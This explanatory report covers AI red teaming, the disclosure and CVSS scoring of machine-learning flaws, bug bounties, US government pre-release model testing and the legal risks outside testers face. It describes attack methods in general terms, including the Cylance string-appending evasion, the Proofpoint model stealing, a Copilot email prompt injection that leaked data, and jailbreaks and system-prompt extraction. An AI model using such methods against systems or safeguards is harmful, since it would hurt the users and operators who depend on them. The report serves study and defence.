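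Facebook's best-documented test was a contest for which the company and its partners offered $1 million in prizes. The company's chief technology officer traced it to a meeting with the red team in spring 2019, when they noticed that forgers were using the latest research to make deepfakes while few researchers worked on detecting them. The prize money was more than three times Microsoft's $300,000 grant call, although it was for detecting deepfakes.

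The contest began in December 2019 with 115,000 videos for training. Contestants could check their progress on a public leaderboard. After it closed in March 2020, the organizers ran the entries on 10,000 clips that no contestant had seen (Meta, *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results*, 2020). Some clips came from the internet, and the organizers altered others by applying face filters, adding images or changing frame rates, to imitate what a forger might do to fool a detector.

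The best score on the public clips was 82.56%, but the best on the unseen clips was 65.18%. The winner had been fourth on the public leaderboard, and the runner-up had been 37th. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) reports that entries with good public scores tended to score well on the unseen clips too. But the public leaderboard was a poor way to choose among the leading entries, and it made all of them look more reliable than they were.

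Facebook called the 65.18% "accuracy", and Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge* took this to mean that the winner was right about 65% of the time. It almost certainly means something else. The organizers ranked entries by log loss, the cross-entropy score from TrojAI, which averages −ln of the probability given to the right answer. The winner's log loss was 0.42798, and

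e^(−0.42798) = 0.6518,

which matches the published accuracy to the last digit. The figure therefore seems to be a kind of average (the geometric mean) of the probabilities the model gave to the right answers, and not the share of clips it labeled correctly.

The share was probably higher. A detector that was right about 85% of clips, and always gave its own answer a probability of 85%, would have a log loss of about 0.42, slightly better than the winner's. The overall results still weren't good, since about 40% of the submissions did worse than a program that answers 0.5 to everything. But this example shows how easily people can misread a single percentage, even one that a company publishes. A red team that reports a success rate should explain how it calculated it.

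After the contest, researchers at Oxford, the National University of Singapore and the Technical University of Munich tried to trick the winning models before their public release. They found ways to cause both false alarms and missed fakes. This was closer to red teaming than the contest itself, and outsiders did the work. However, they attacked the contestants' models rather than the detector Facebook put into service. Meta describes that detector as a combination of eight EfficientNet neural networks. The five winning entries also used EfficientNet networks, so Facebook's detector may well have had similar weaknesses, but the company gave no comparable results for it. Facebook's own researchers also entered the contest, though they were ineligible for prizes, and technical problems kept their final entry off the final leaderboard.

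Biometric Update's complaint that the contest had produced few if any usable insights seems too harsh, because Facebook tested against unseen data, published a disappointing result and admitted that the problem was far from solved. The same information about Facebook's content filters would have helped someone assessing them.

### Microsoft, MITRE and the Pentagon

Microsoft officially set up its AI Red Team in 2018, two years before the June 2020 passage, to look for ordinary security flaws and for evasion attacks on the models of the time. Microsoft lists the Threat Matrix and Counterfit among the results of this work.

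Bullwinkel and colleagues give figures only from 2021 onward. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products, or roughly 20 operations a year. The paper doesn't give the number of AI products Microsoft released in that time, so an outsider can't work out what share the team tested.

The totals are also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2024 statement that all its generative AI products went through several rounds of red teaming. The central team ran fewer operations than there were products, so it can't have given each product several operations of its own. Other Microsoft teams may have run the extra rounds, or Microsoft may count several rounds within one operation. Either would be reasonable, but they would mean quite different amounts of testing.

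Bullwinkel and colleagues' paper is good evidence that Microsoft attacks its own systems, but much weaker evidence that it fixes the problems it finds. The paper describes five operations in detail, without naming the products, and only one description includes a fix. In that case, an AI service for processing video had an ordinary flaw in its supporting software, an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal resources. Microsoft updated the component and isolated it from the network. The other four cases concern how the models themselves behaved, and for these the paper reports what the red team tried but not what the product team did about it.

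MITRE doesn't sell the models it examines, which makes it more independent of the vendors, although it does much of its work for the government. By 2023 it had an AI Red Teaming Lab. MITRE (2023) announced a plug-in, built with Microsoft, that let security staff imitate attacks on machine learning systems without being experts in machine learning. MITRE (2024) recommended that the government publish red-teaming and test reports on the AI it uses, "where appropriate", which suggests that agencies weren't routinely publishing them.

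The Pentagon's red team for machine learning works for a buyer, so it has no launch date to meet and less reason than a vendor's team to go easy on a product. But the military has more reason than a vendor to keep its findings secret, because publishing a weakness in a system that soldiers rely on would help an enemy.

| Team | Works for | Attacked | Made public | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
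| Facebook | The company | Its content filters | Detailed contest results, little about the filters | Apparently none |
| Microsoft | The company | Its own AI products | Totals and five unnamed cases | Apparently none; product teams decide on fixes |
| MITRE | Mostly the US government | Systems containing models | Tools and a catalog of attacks | None over vendors |
| Pentagon | The buyer | Military AI | Very little | The department can decline to use a system |

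The last column may matter most. A company's red team might discover, four days before launch, that a chatbot reveals other customers' records. If the team can only advise, the decision whether to delay falls to a manager whose bonus may depend on launching on time. A company could settle this in advance by naming who can delay a launch and which findings require a delay. Neither Facebook nor Microsoft seems to have published such a rule for its AI red team.

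### How the term came to include harmful output

The term "red team" comes from American military simulations of the 1960s, and security departments later adopted it. Its meaning was widening before chatbots became popular. In June 2022, Tech Brew (2022) reported that the AI red teams at Microsoft, Meta and Google were looking for bias as well as security flaws.

The change accelerated after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Microsoft's team had concentrated on application security in 2021, but its operations increasingly tested for harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. Testers also began to pose as users who meant no harm. In one operation, they played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot would respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user comes across it by accident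 than when someone has worked hard to produce it.

In August 2023, with the White House's support, members of the public attacked chatbots at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Canton, who had led Facebook's AI red team and by then worked on responsible AI at Meta, told KQED that the point was to find failures that would surprise the companies. Meta had used 350 red teamers on its language model Llama 2, according to Shrivastava. Fortune (2023) described a researcher who got ChatGPT to write phishing emails and a recipe for wiping out humanity.

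These tests are worthwhile, but they can displace other security testing without anyone noticing. Suppose a bank hires 20 people for a week to make its new chatbot say offensive things. They succeed 30 times, and the bank adds a filter. The bank can now announce that it has red-teamed its AI, even though nobody has checked whether a customer can extract another customer's records or copy the model through its public interface. Nor has anyone tested for poisoning, which takes more work because the testers have to plant data and then have someone retrain the model.

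Harmful text is also harder to score than an ordinary security flaw, which testers can usually reproduce and whose seriousness they can usually agree on. When a model gives an offensive reply, testers may not know why it did or how likely it is to do so again, and people disagree about what counts as offensive. A claim of red teaming from 2020 and one from 2024 may therefore describe different work, even at the same company. Readers can compare the claims by checking which attacks in the 2019 taxonomy the testers tried.

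### The charge of security theater

Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined recent cases of red teaming in industry and surveyed the research on it. They found it unclear what the term means, what part red teaming should play in regulation and how it relates to the older practice in cybersecurity. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They propose a bank of questions to guide future red teaming.

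The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls red teaming a great starting point but far from "a panacea" (Bajema 2024, *How Red Teaming Goes Wrong in AI*).

Bullwinkel and colleagues answer the skeptics by setting a more modest goal. They don't think anyone can guarantee that a model is secure. They cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance at all of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will bring it out. The aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, earns the attacker *V* and costs *c*, then attacking pays as long as

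*pV* > *c*.

For example, suppose a successful scam earns $500 and each attempt costs $1. At a success rate of 2%, an attempt earns $10 on average, so the scammer will keep going. If repeated rounds of red teaming and repair bring the rate down to 0.1%, the average falls to 50 cents and the scammer loses money. The red teaming was useful even though the system can still be broken. Bullwinkel and colleagues hope that prompt injection will eventually become like the buffer overflow, which still exists but does much less damage than it did in the early 2000s.

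The argument is sound, with two reservations. Some attackers, including governments and people who want to embarrass a company, don't care about money. And Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves write that breaking the restrictions on most models is still cheap. If an attempt costs a tenth of a cent, a scammer makes a good profit even when only 0.1% of attempts succeed.

The two sides mostly agree that red teaming can prove a system has a flaw, but that failing to break a system proves very little. The critics are right about how companies use the term in public, because a bare statement that red teaming took place is compatible with almost anything. But the charge of theater is unfair to a team that records its attempts, gets the flaws fixed and attacks again. Outsiders can't tell whether a company does this, and companies have little reason to tell them. Fortune noted in 2023 that serious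 hacks of AI systems, reported regularly a few years earlier, were by then "barely disclosed".

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ask how red teams could standardize their practices so that organizations can communicate their methods and findings clearly. If organizations agreed to report even the number of attempts and the success rate before and after a fix, much of the dispute would be removed.

### Government testing before release in 2026

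Outside testers now get access to many of the most capable models before the public does. On May 5, 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow government staff to evaluate models before release and continue testing them afterward, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

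Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024 and had since renegotiated them. Of the four companies in the June 2020 passage, Google and Microsoft are among the five with agreements, but IBM and Meta are not.

This is much more independent than anything the companies offered in 2020. But the center mainly examines what a model could help someone do, such as hack a network or make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards for this purpose. Testing these versions is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could get past the safeguards of the version on sale. NIST includes research on AI security in the agreements, so the center may be testing those safeguards as well.

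The agreements are voluntary. NIST's announcement mentions no power to delay a release and does not include the results of the 40 evaluations. The center still lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026 because several bills to provide it had not passed. Its position is also awkward because the Commerce Department made it both industry's main contact in the government and an examiner of industry's products.

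*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models in August 2026, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. More than a month later, the White House still hadn't published the text, CBS News reported on September 10 in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders couldn't tell what a company would have to do to pass or whether it could fail.

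The center also has to be independent of politicians. Officials pushed out one director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic. Chris Fall had replaced him by May 2026. The government has since renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes its agreements with companies as voluntary. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. None of this shows that anyone changed a test result. But an administration in a dispute with one developer, or eager to promote another, could be tempted to change one, and outsiders would have trouble noticing while the results stay unpublished.

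Voluntary access also depends on the companies' continued goodwill. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. The institute did test at least one later model, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, and described the tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

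## Checking how reported flaws were received, scored and fixed

A red team's findings go to colleagues who asked for them. An outsider who finds a flaw has to get the report to the right company, which then has to decide whether it describes a security flaw at all. Software companies had routines for this long before 2020. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, use a standard framework that divides the work into six services:

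- discovery, or finding the flaw
- intake, or receiving the report and deciding how urgent it is
- analysis, or working out the cause and possible remedies
- coordination, or getting the information to everyone who has to act on it
- disclosure, or telling the public
- response, in which organizations find the affected systems they own and fix or protect them

The four authors, who all worked at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, asked as a thought experiment what would happen to each service if machine learning flaws got CVE identifiers, as other software flaws do. Two of them had already written up a real case in which a neural network misclassified malware as harmless.

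### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, found an easy way to get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that uses a neural network to judge whether a program is malicious. The network relied heavily on strings, the text inside a program file, and had a strong bias in favor of one game. The researchers used an evasion attack: they could append a selected list of strings to a malicious file and make the network classify it as harmless, without stopping the malware from working. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the attack worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The project, including the blog post, took about a week.

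Spring and colleagues expected discovery to change less than the other services. The main change would be many new finders, because researchers had published more than 1,900 papers on adversarial examples since 2014. But these finders often don't think of their results as vulnerabilities. Skylight, for example, published its method on July 18 without warning the vendor, BlackBerry Cylance. One of the researchers told SearchSecurity that they "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability, rather a passive bypass".

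In ordinary security work, most people who find a flaw warn the vendor first so that it can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. Researchers who study attacks on models tend to publish without warning anyone. Academics are under pressure to publish quickly, and many of their results concern a general method, so there may be no particular company to warn. Skylight did have a company to warn, because it had tested one product from one vendor.

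BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the flaw within three days but denied that the bypass was "universal", because it defeated only one component of the product, in certain circumstances. The company's own tests put the success rate at 50%. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives both this figure and Skylight's, which it puts at about 85%, and concludes that an attacker would need little effort either way. Suppose an attacker has five different malicious programs, and the trick works on each with an independent chance of 50%. At least one gets through with probability

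1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97.

BlackBerry added checks for manipulated features to the parser, which extracts a file's features for the network. It also changed the model to detect when a few features outweighed the rest, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. These changes were better than blocking the strings on Skylight's list, a quick fix that one of the researchers had predicted attackers would easily defeat.

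The company told CERT/CC that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability, but CERT/CC doubted this. It expected the patch to stop Skylight's strings and make similar attacks harder, but thought an attacker could almost certainly still use the remaining features to evade detection. It based this on experience with face recognition and self-driving cars, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files gives attackers less freedom than they have in those fields. It therefore advised customers to add other layers of detection, such as a filter on the email server. The next day, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency passed on the advice in its alert *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

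In September, BlackBerry published the results of an outside test in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019). The testing firm SE Labs altered common malware of different types, using Skylight's technique and some others that attackers might try. The product's machine learning features caught every variation. This is much better evidence of a repair than Facebook gave for its nudity filter, because someone outside the company tried variations on the original attack. But BlackBerry commissioned the test, and its post doesn't give the number of files or mention false alarms. False alarms matter because a product that blocked every program would have passed the test.

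CERT/CC listed no CVE identifier for the flaw. Many organizations use these identifiers to track repairs, so their usual tools may never have shown them the flaw. The omission probably did little harm in this case, because BlackBerry sent the patch to customers automatically.

### A flaw without a vendor

BlackBerry could improve its product because its own engineers had chosen the features. The deeper weakness, that an attacker can mislead a trained network, affects the whole field. Spring and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a flaw can occur, from most specific to most abstract.

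| Level | Example | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A server on which anyone can overwrite system files | The server's administrator |
| Implementation | A buffer overflow in the machine learning library TensorFlow | The library's developers |
| Protocol | A flaw in the rules by which Bluetooth devices communicate | The standards body, followed by the manufacturers |
| Algorithm | A weakness in MD5, a method of computing a file's digital fingerprint | The standards body can advise against it; its users have to replace it |

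Anything built on a flawed protocol or algorithm inherits the flaw unless its builders find a way around it. The existing system for handling reported flaws can deal with the buffer overflow in TensorFlow, since TensorFlow's developers can correct the code and release a new version. Flaws in algorithms are much less familiar to security teams. Most past cases involved cryptography, and the last one these teams had to deal with was probably the practical attack on MD5 in 2008.

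On March 19, 2020, CERT/CC published a note on gradient descent, VU#425163, describing an algorithm flaw that affects a large share of the image, speech and malware classifiers in use. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, preparing an attack took between a few seconds and several weeks on ordinary computers. The note's examples include the Tesla stickers and a similar demonstration from January 2020, in which researchers projected images onto the road, which would also work from a drone.

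A note normally lists the affected vendors and what each has done. This one lists none, and CERT/CC notified none, because the note doesn't describe a specific product. Deciding whom to notify would have been hard, since companies seldom disclose which algorithms they use and nobody keeps a list of which products contain which ones. MD5 at least has a standards body responsible for its specification, but nobody maintains the basic method of training neural networks by gradient descent, which dates from the 1980s. Spring and colleagues considered treating the scientists who published the method as the vendor, but found this "a poor fit" because the scientists aren't responsible for maintaining it.

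There is also no patch, because nobody knows which part of the method to change. CERT/CC wrote that it was unaware of a specific practical solution. As partial solutions, it recommended that developers use adversarial training, which makes attacks much harder but doesn't rule them out, and surround the model with other defenses, as they would any other software. It warned against two popular alternatives, cleaning up inputs before they reach the model and hiding the information an attacker would use to calculate how to alter an input. Neither works against an attacker who knows it is being used.

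Responding to a flaw is also difficult without a vendor and a patch. A security team normally runs a scanner that identifies the version of each program on its computers and looks up the known flaws in that version. No simple scan reveals how a vendor trained the model inside a product, so Spring and colleagues expected that teams would have to search mostly by hand. They also expected that some teams would know exactly which of their systems were vulnerable but have no fix to apply. Such a team could still restrict who can send inputs to the model, or decide that the product isn't worth the risk. For example, a bank that used face recognition to open a vault could also require a key card.

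### Scores of 10, 0 and 3.7

At intake, many organizations use CVSS scores to help prioritize reports. Spring and colleagues tried to score VU#425163, following CVSS guidance to assume the reasonable worst case. An attacker might reach the model over a network and automate the attack, without needing an account or any action by a user. Fooling the model can also affect whatever it controls. They rated the damage to both integrity and availability as high, because the model gives wrong answers and a car might crash. Even with no damage to confidentiality, the score was 10.0, the maximum.

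In its published note on gradient descent, CERT/CC left every component of the score blank, and the base score appears as 0. It did the same in its note on Cylance, so the zero doesn't mean it judged the flaw harmless. But anyone who sorted notes by score would find the gradient descent note at the bottom, though its writers could just as easily have put it at the top.

Neither number is very useful. The "reasonable worst case" is fairly clear for a flaw in a browser, but harder to determine for a flaw in gradient descent, which people use for everything from photo albums to cars. Spring and colleagues suspected that the problem lay mainly with CVSS, which had drawn similar complaints when used for medical devices and robots.

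A flaw's score is easier to check when the flaw is in a single product. An early example is CVE-2019-20634, a flaw in the security company Proofpoint's email filter. The filter wrote its spam scores into the hidden headers of messages. Anyone who collected enough of these scores could train a copy of the filter's model, study the copy to learn what earned a good score, and write malicious emails accordingly. The attack combines model stealing with evasion. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published the flaw on March 30, 2020. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) links to slides from a 2019 hacker conference, so the method had apparently been public for about half a year by then.

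In Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company gave the flaw a base score of 3.7, which counts as low. It rated the attack as complex, the damage to confidentiality as low, and the damage to integrity and availability as none. For a flaw that doesn't spread beyond the vulnerable component, the CVSS formula is

score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)] + *E*, rounded up to one decimal place.

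Here *C*, *I* and *A* stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. *E* measures how easy the attack is, and Proofpoint's answers make it about 2.22. That gives

6.42 × 0.22 + 2.22 ≈ 3.63, which rounds up to 3.7.

Proofpoint therefore scored the flaw as a small leak of information. But the point of the attack is to get malicious emails past the filter, and a filter that gives them good scores is producing wrong answers. If the damage to integrity is also low instead of none, the score becomes

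6.42 × (1 − 0.78 × 0.78) + 2.22 ≈ 4.73, which rounds up to 4.8.

That counts as medium. The flaw's rating can also change between low and medium depending on the version of CVSS used. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it in *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) as 3.7 (low) under version 3 and 4.3 (medium) under version 2.

Proofpoint had some good arguments for a low severity score. The copied model was only one of its spam detectors and played no part in detecting viruses. The score in the headers was an intermediate figure that the product didn't directly use to block messages. Most customers also used a newer detector that adjusts to each recipient in real time. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copied model might soon be out of date.

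Proofpoint's remedy was weaker. The company acknowledged that every version of the product was affected, but it offered no patch and asked customers to change their settings. It recommended rejecting mail to nonexistent addresses at once, because otherwise another mail server might bounce the message back to the attacker with the scores still in the headers. Customers could also stop the filter from adding the scores, which Proofpoint said wouldn't make the product less effective. Proofpoint could presumably have left the scores out by default, though some customers used them to see how the filter was working. Both changes make it harder for an attacker to collect scores, but the model remains as easy to fool as before.

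NVD also files the flaw under "Incorrect Comparison", a general category that doesn't mention copying a model. In 2020 the public catalog of software weaknesses had one entry on attacks against models. It covered mishandled adversarial inputs and didn't fit this flaw well either. Spring and colleagues noted that the other ten attacks in the 2019 taxonomy by Microsoft and Harvard still needed entries.

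### Whether a model can have a CVE identifier

US civilian agencies usually interpret an instruction to patch "all known vulnerabilities" as covering those in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with CVE identifiers. An agency may therefore have no duty to act on a flaw without one. Assigning an identifier to gradient descent would give agencies a duty that they couldn't fulfill by installing a patch.

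Spring and colleagues applied the CVE program's 2020 rules to VU#425163. Under those rules, a flaw is a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one. VU#425163 concerns gradient descent, which has no owner, so a numbering authority, one of about 120 organizations that can assign CVE identifiers, would decide. The authority considers whether the flaw violates a product's security policy or does harm. Such a policy could be a limit on errors. For example, if a vendor sells a malware detector on the basis that it misses at most 2% of malware, an attacker who can make it miss half has violated that policy.

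The rules also determine how many identifiers to assign. If developers can use an algorithm securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier; otherwise, a single identifier covers all the affected products. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so the rules favored one identifier for the entire class.

Several people at CERT/CC still disagreed. They thought the flaw belonged in the catalog of general weaknesses, alongside "buffer overflow", because it had no owner and no complete fix, and because some models never receive inputs from an attacker. The paper doesn't resolve the disagreement. The skeptics seem to have the stronger argument about gradient descent. An identifier that applied to nearly every neural network wouldn't help a buyer choose between two of them, and a security team might learn to ignore it.

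Identifiers for individual models are more promising. The paper's example is a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from two widely used models for detecting people. Because the flaw concerns particular models and a particular attack, the advice can be specific. A site that uses one of the models to spot intruders could switch to infrared cameras, because a T-shirt that shows a misleading heat pattern is much harder to make. Spring and colleagues expected at most several hundred such identifiers a year, compared with about 20,000 for all software in 2019.

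Every new model would come with at least one open entry because, as far as anyone knew, an attacker could fool any model whose defenses they understood. Developers also copy and adapt popular models, and tracking all the resulting versions would take a lot of work. Researchers might stop sharing their models if they thought an entry would hurt their reputation.

The CVE program has assigned identifiers to flaws in products that contain models. Early examples are the Proofpoint flaw and CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID. Apple fixed the Face ID flaw by improving the machine learning models but gave no details. The program's operational rules, in force since August 2024, forbid numbering authorities to accept or reject a flaw solely because of the type of technology involved. The rules name AI and machine learning.

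The system worked fairly well in a more recent case. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a critical flaw in its Copilot assistant for office software. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant leak the recipient's data, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The identifier covers only this route to the data in this product, and language models still have a general tendency to follow instructions hidden in text.

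### One altered image and Microsoft's bug bars

Before a company requests an identifier, it has to decide whether to accept the report as a security flaw. Microsoft has published its criteria for this decision since 2019 and has changed them a lot. A researcher might report, for example, that changing a few pixels in an image makes a Microsoft model misread it.

In November 2019, Marshall and colleagues organized their bug bar by type of attack. An engineer who received a report of changed pixels would begin by matching it to the entry for "adversarial perturbation".

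Microsoft replaced this approach in August 2023. Under its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, an altered input counts only if it consistently leads to wrong outputs and the finder can demonstrate an effect on security. A picture that the model happens to misclassify doesn't qualify, nor does a trick whose result only the attacker sees.

The current bug bar bases severity on what the attacker gains. For example, an AI office assistant might automatically send an employee's bank details in reply to any form it recognizes as coming from the payroll department. An attacker could email the employee a form with altered pixels, which the assistant would mistake for a payroll form and answer with the bank details.

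| Result of the altered image | 2019 bug bar | 2023 criteria | Current bug bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant shows the attacker a wrong description of the image | Adversarial perturbation | Out of scope | Content-related issue, no severity |
| It sends the attacker the bank details after the employee clicks "approve" | Adversarial perturbation | In scope, with higher severity | Important |
| It sends them without a click | Adversarial perturbation | In scope, with higher severity | Critical |

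The altered pixels could be identical in all three cases. Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is, so the table is only a guide.

The change makes sense. If an attacker can fool every model, a company that treated each altered image as a security flaw would have an endless queue of reports and might miss the one about bank details. The change also directs engineers toward repairs they can make. They may not be able to stop the model from misreading forms, but they can require an employee to confirm the request through another channel before the assistant sends bank details.

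However, the current table defines serious consequences narrowly, as taking another user's data or performing privileged actions on that user's behalf. An attacker who alters a violent image so that a filter lets it through to thousands of other users has done neither. Microsoft would probably class the attack as a content-related issue with no severity, although under the 2023 criteria the effect on other users would have raised its severity. A warehouse robot that runs into a worker because it misread a sign is also hard to classify. Microsoft reserves the right to decide how to classify cases that the table doesn't cover.

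Microsoft assesses reports of harmful content separately, under its Responsible AI principles, and gives them no severity rating. An outsider who reports that a chatbot encourages self-harm therefore can't look up how serious Microsoft considers the problem, whereas someone who reports a data leak can.

Microsoft has also changed its policy on system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. In 2023 it listed extracting a system prompt as a new type of vulnerability and rated the severity by how confidential the prompt was. It now treats such extraction as out of scope, whatever the prompt contains. Microsoft doesn't give a reason in its current bug bar, but a likely one is that a prompt can't reliably be kept secret, so developers shouldn't put passwords or customer data in it. Extracting another user's input still counts as a vulnerability,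 which Microsoft rates as important if the input is confidential.

Copying a model can be rated critical under the current bug bar if the model's design or weights are confidential. Proofpoint gave the copying of its spam model a low severity score. The two cases aren't quite comparable, since the people who found Proofpoint's flaw copied only an intermediate score, but the difference shows how much the rating depends on whether a company regards the model as a valuable secret or as a replaceable part of a product.

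### What bug bounties pay for

In a bug bounty program, a company pays outsiders to report flaws, and its price list is good evidence of which flaws it wants to hear about. In December 2024, Microsoft offered between $12,000 and $30,000 for a critical flaw in its Copilot products, depending on the quality of the report, and between $4,000 and $12,000 for an important one. The same rates applied to manipulating a model's answers, tampering with its training, and inferring confidential information from its answers.

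Microsoft's 2024 terms paid nothing for flaws rated moderate or low, which excluded some attacks that matter to the people whose data a company holds. Microsoft's current bug bar gives a rating of moderate at most to membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If Microsoft applied that rating under the 2024 terms, a researcher who proved this for a named patient's record would have received no money.

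Other companies have set different limits on what their bounties cover. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it paid up to $20,000 for security flaws but excluded jailbreaks and other problems with the content its models produce. OpenAI said these problems don't fit a bounty well because they are seldom separate bugs that someone can fix directly. Google took a similar position when it started a bounty for AI products in October 2025. It paid for reports of attacks such as making an assistant unlock a door or leak a user's email, and asked people to report harmful content through the feedback button in the product.

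Anthropic's August 2024 bounty covered some of what the others left out. It offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. A universal jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards on many different questions. Anthropic invited a limited group of testers and gave them a specific safeguard to defeat, so it could judge success fairly clearly. It couldn't have done that if it had asked the public to report any objectionable output.

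A feedback button is a poor substitute for a disclosure program, even though OpenAI and Google had a reasonable argument about harmful content. Someone who reports a flaw through the button usually gets no case number, severity rating or date for a fix, so nobody can check later what the company did.

### Proposals for sharing flaw reports

In 2025 Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a broader reporting system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They use "flaw" to cover security vulnerabilities, safety problems and other failures, so a finder wouldn't have to prove that a harmful answer is a security matter to have a report accepted. Finders would fill in a standard form identifying the system and explaining how to reproduce the problem. Companies would run disclosure programs open to all these flaws, with legal protection for people who test in good faith.

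They also want better ways to share reports among companies, such as a center that passes each report to everyone it may affect. This would address one of the problems with VU#425163. Suppose a student finds a sentence that defeats the safeguards of six companies' chatbots. Today the student may have to find six reporting forms, each with its own rules, and a seventh company whose model has the same weakness may never hear about it. A coordination center would forward a single report from the student to all seven.

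The center couldn't supply a fix that doesn't exist, and a company could still receive a report and do nothing. The proposal would be stronger if, once the danger had passed, the center also published when each company received a report and how it replied. CERT/CC's note on Cylance already contains most of this information. In contrast, the EU's new reporting duty for digital products begins only when attackers are using a flaw.

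Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse for software flaws that people find with the help of AI, isn't responsible for any of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* described it in July 2026, and according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it doesn't replace existing disclosure programs.

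## Checking whether outside testers were protected from legal action

Outsiders found the flaws in Tesla's lane keeping, Cylance's antivirus product and Proofpoint's email filter. In the United States, testing another company's product can lead to a lawsuit or even a criminal charge. A company that promises to secure its models but can still sue the people who break them can influence how much evidence against it reaches the public. Some researchers will test anyway, but others will pick a safer subject or keep quiet about what they find.

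### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act before 2021

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which covers practically every computer connected to the internet. In their 2020 paper on legal risks, Siva Kumar and colleagues examined how two of its provisions apply to attacks on machine learning systems:

- Section 1030(a)(2) prohibits intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtaining information.
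- Section 1030(a)(5)(A) prohibits knowingly sending a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorization. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

Breaking either provision is a crime, and anyone who suffers a loss as a result can also sue.

People who test a model through its public interface usually have an account and send queries rather than breaking in, so their legal risk depends mostly on what it means to exceed authorized access. In 2020 the federal appeals courts disagreed about this, and a researcher could lose a case in Boston that they would have won in San Francisco. Four of the courts, covering regions that include Massachusetts, Illinois and Texas, read the phrase broadly. They held that people with permission to use a computer could break the law by using it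 for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaching a contract, a policy or the terms of service. Three others, covering New York and California among other states, held that users broke the law only if they got around a technical barrier to reach information that was closed to them for any purpose.

### Eight attacks under the two readings

Siva Kumar and colleagues imagined a paid image recognition service. The tester is an ordinary customer who knows nothing about the algorithm or the training data, and can only send images and read the answers. The authors based the service's terms on those Google used for its own programming interfaces. Customers may not:

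1. reverse engineer the service or try to extract its source code
2. interfere with the service or disrupt it
3. scrape content, build databases from it or keep permanent copies
4. copy or modify the content, or create a derivative work from it
5. misrepresent who made or owns it

The authors then asked whether each type of attack would break the law.

| Attack | Exceeds access, narrow reading | Exceeds access, broad reading | Causes damage |
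|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
| Model inversion | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference | No | Possible | No |
| Model stealing | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
| Supply-chain attack | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting an ordinary software bug | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In an evasion attack, suppose the tester uploads an X-ray with added noise, and the service labels an abnormal scan as normal. On the narrow reading, this is legal because the tester got around no technical barrier. On the broad reading, the terms of service matter, but the tester has not reverse engineered anything, disrupted the service, built a database or made a derivative work. The query also causes no damage, since it doesn't delete or corrupt anything and the service still works for everyone else.

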